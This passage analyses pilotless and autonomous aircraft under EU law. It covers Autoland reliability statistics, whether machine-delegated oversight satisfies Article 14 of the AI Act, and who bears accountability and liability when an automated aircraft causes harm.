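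One successful use of Autoland is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, so confidence in the system has to come from Garmin's tests and certification. But an emergency system needs much less proof than one that lands every flight. Suppose Autoland failed once in 20 uses and started only when a pilot suddenly collapsed. The NLR study cites a rate of 0.45 collapses per 10 million flight hours, so a collapse followed by an Autoland failure would happen about once in 440 million flight hours. An uncrewed aircraft that relied on the same system for every landing would crash on one flight in 20.

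This advantage depends on when the system activates. If it also took over in cases of subtle incapacitation, which pilots in the NLR survey reported about twice per 1,000 flight hours, the same failure rate would mean one failed landing per 10,000 flight hours. Designers who make Autoland more sensitive therefore also have to make it more reliable. The King Air activation, for example, added a fully automatic landing to a flight that still had two working pilots.

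### Whether delegated oversight satisfies Article 14

With Autoland, a person can usually try to intervene. Delegated oversight is for flights on which nobody can, so it is much harder to reconcile with a law that requires human oversight. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". An oversight system is not a natural person, so on a literal reading Level 3B is incompatible with Article 14.

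One reply is that Article 14 lets developers build oversight measures into the product. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions built-in operational constraints that the system can't override. A programmed rule that forces a go-around when two positions disagree is such a constraint.

The "period in which they are in use" could also mean the years an aircraft type is in service, rather than each minute of each flight. If so, people can oversee a fleet by studying its records, changing its limits and grounding it when something looks wrong. Lawyers call this human-in-command. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* distinguishes it from human-on-the-loop, where a person monitors the particular process as it runs. Human-in-command allows the process to be fully automatic.

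*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI agents, supports this with an argument from research on supervisory control. The more of a process a machine carries out, the less a supervisor can monitor without losing the benefit of automation, so the supervisor's work moves to before and after the automated part. In aviation, that would mean choosing the route and setting the weather limits beforehand, and reviewing the flight afterward.

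In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, an article about an earlier version of the concept paper, EASA's Guillaume Soudain said that "none of these cases will fully escape human oversight". He made full oversight of the design phase a precondition at every level, and for Level 3B he also expected "extremely powerful" safety and security analyses and an ethics-based assessment. The precondition alone doesn't satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight during use.

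Recital 73 also gives only limited support to delegated oversight. Besides the constraints, it calls for the system to respond to the human operator, and an aircraft flying with no end user has no operator to respond to. According to African Pilot (2026), the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA insist that human override must remain possible at all times. That would rule out Level 3B altogether, and Level 3A whenever the link fails.

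The strongest practical argument for delegated oversight is that a person nominally in charge may oversee very little. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on oversight law, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Clinicians reading one scan at a time can check the machine far more easily than an operator with 20 drones. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and an independent system that checks the position ten times a second may reduce the risk more than that operator.

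The fact that a person who merely watches may add little safety doesn't make a machine's checking human oversight, though it does mean that following the law's wording may not always serve its purpose. EASA has some room to address this because aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account. A rule that allowed delegated oversight in flight would be easiest to defend if it also required named people to review the flights and gave them the power to stop the fleet the same day. Without such people, delegated oversight would not meet the law's wording, and in the long run it would not serve the purpose either, because nobody would notice the kinds of failure that the monitor's designers had left out.

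Public opinion may also limit what EASA proposes. According to Money.ro, the agency plans to survey the public on whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment.

### Who is accountable when the machine decides

The end user remains accountable at Levels 1 and 2, but in September 2026 EASA still treated accountability at Level 3 as an open question. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggested that they ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision "in the case of advanced automation", but it did not suggest an answer.

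Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, writing in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), argues that regulators have to define the authority under which a machine operates as well as certify it. Yi's example is an air taxi that can calculate a new route when circumstances change in mid-air. Tests can show that the new route is flyable, but not whether the machine may choose it if it saves the passenger four minutes and takes the aircraft over a crowded school playground. A person or company has to decide that beforehand and should answer for the decision.

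For an accident, the fairest approach is to ask who could have prevented it:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The company sent the aircraft into weather outside its approved conditions | The company operating the aircraft |
| The model failed in approved conditions more often than its maker had stated | The manufacturer |
| The oversight system missed a fault that it was built to catch | The manufacturer of the oversight system |
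| A remote operator had enough time and information and chose a closed landing site | The remote operator |
| The model made one of the rare errors that the authority had accepted when approving it | Nobody in particular |

At Level 3A, the remote operator is the most likely to get too much of the blame, because they were the last person who could have acted. If the alert arrived while the operator was dealing with another drone, the company that assigned 20 drones to one person had more control over the outcome. The Überlingen collision is a precedent for looking beyond the person on duty, because its official causes included management's tolerance of a single controller working at night.

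The last row of the table applies only to systems that authorities approve on statistical evidence. If a regulator accepts one hazardous failure in 10 million approaches, that failure may eventually happen even if everyone did their job. Blaming someone is then pointless, but the victims still need compensation. The Montreal Convention, an international treaty, already requires airlines to compensate passengers for death or injury, up to a set limit, without proof of fault. The simplest solution would be to extend that principle to everyone a pilotless aircraft harms, including people on the ground.

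European law offers less help with proving fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have adapted court procedure to the difficulty of obtaining evidence about AI systems, but the Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that no successor is planned. The family of someone killed by a cargo drone could still sue its manufacturer for a defective product, but would have to argue about a model whose data and test results the manufacturer holds.

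ECA and IFALPA hold that accountability can't be automated. Level 3 can meet that principle if someone outside the aircraft takes on the accountability that a captain has now. European rules already require an airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to pay for safe operations. For a pilotless fleet, the same manager could answer for the approved conditions, the number of aircraft per operator and the decision to keep flying after an incident. The manager would need records of what each aircraft detected, what the oversight system checked and when it alerted anyone. Investigators and lawyers for victims' families would need the same records.
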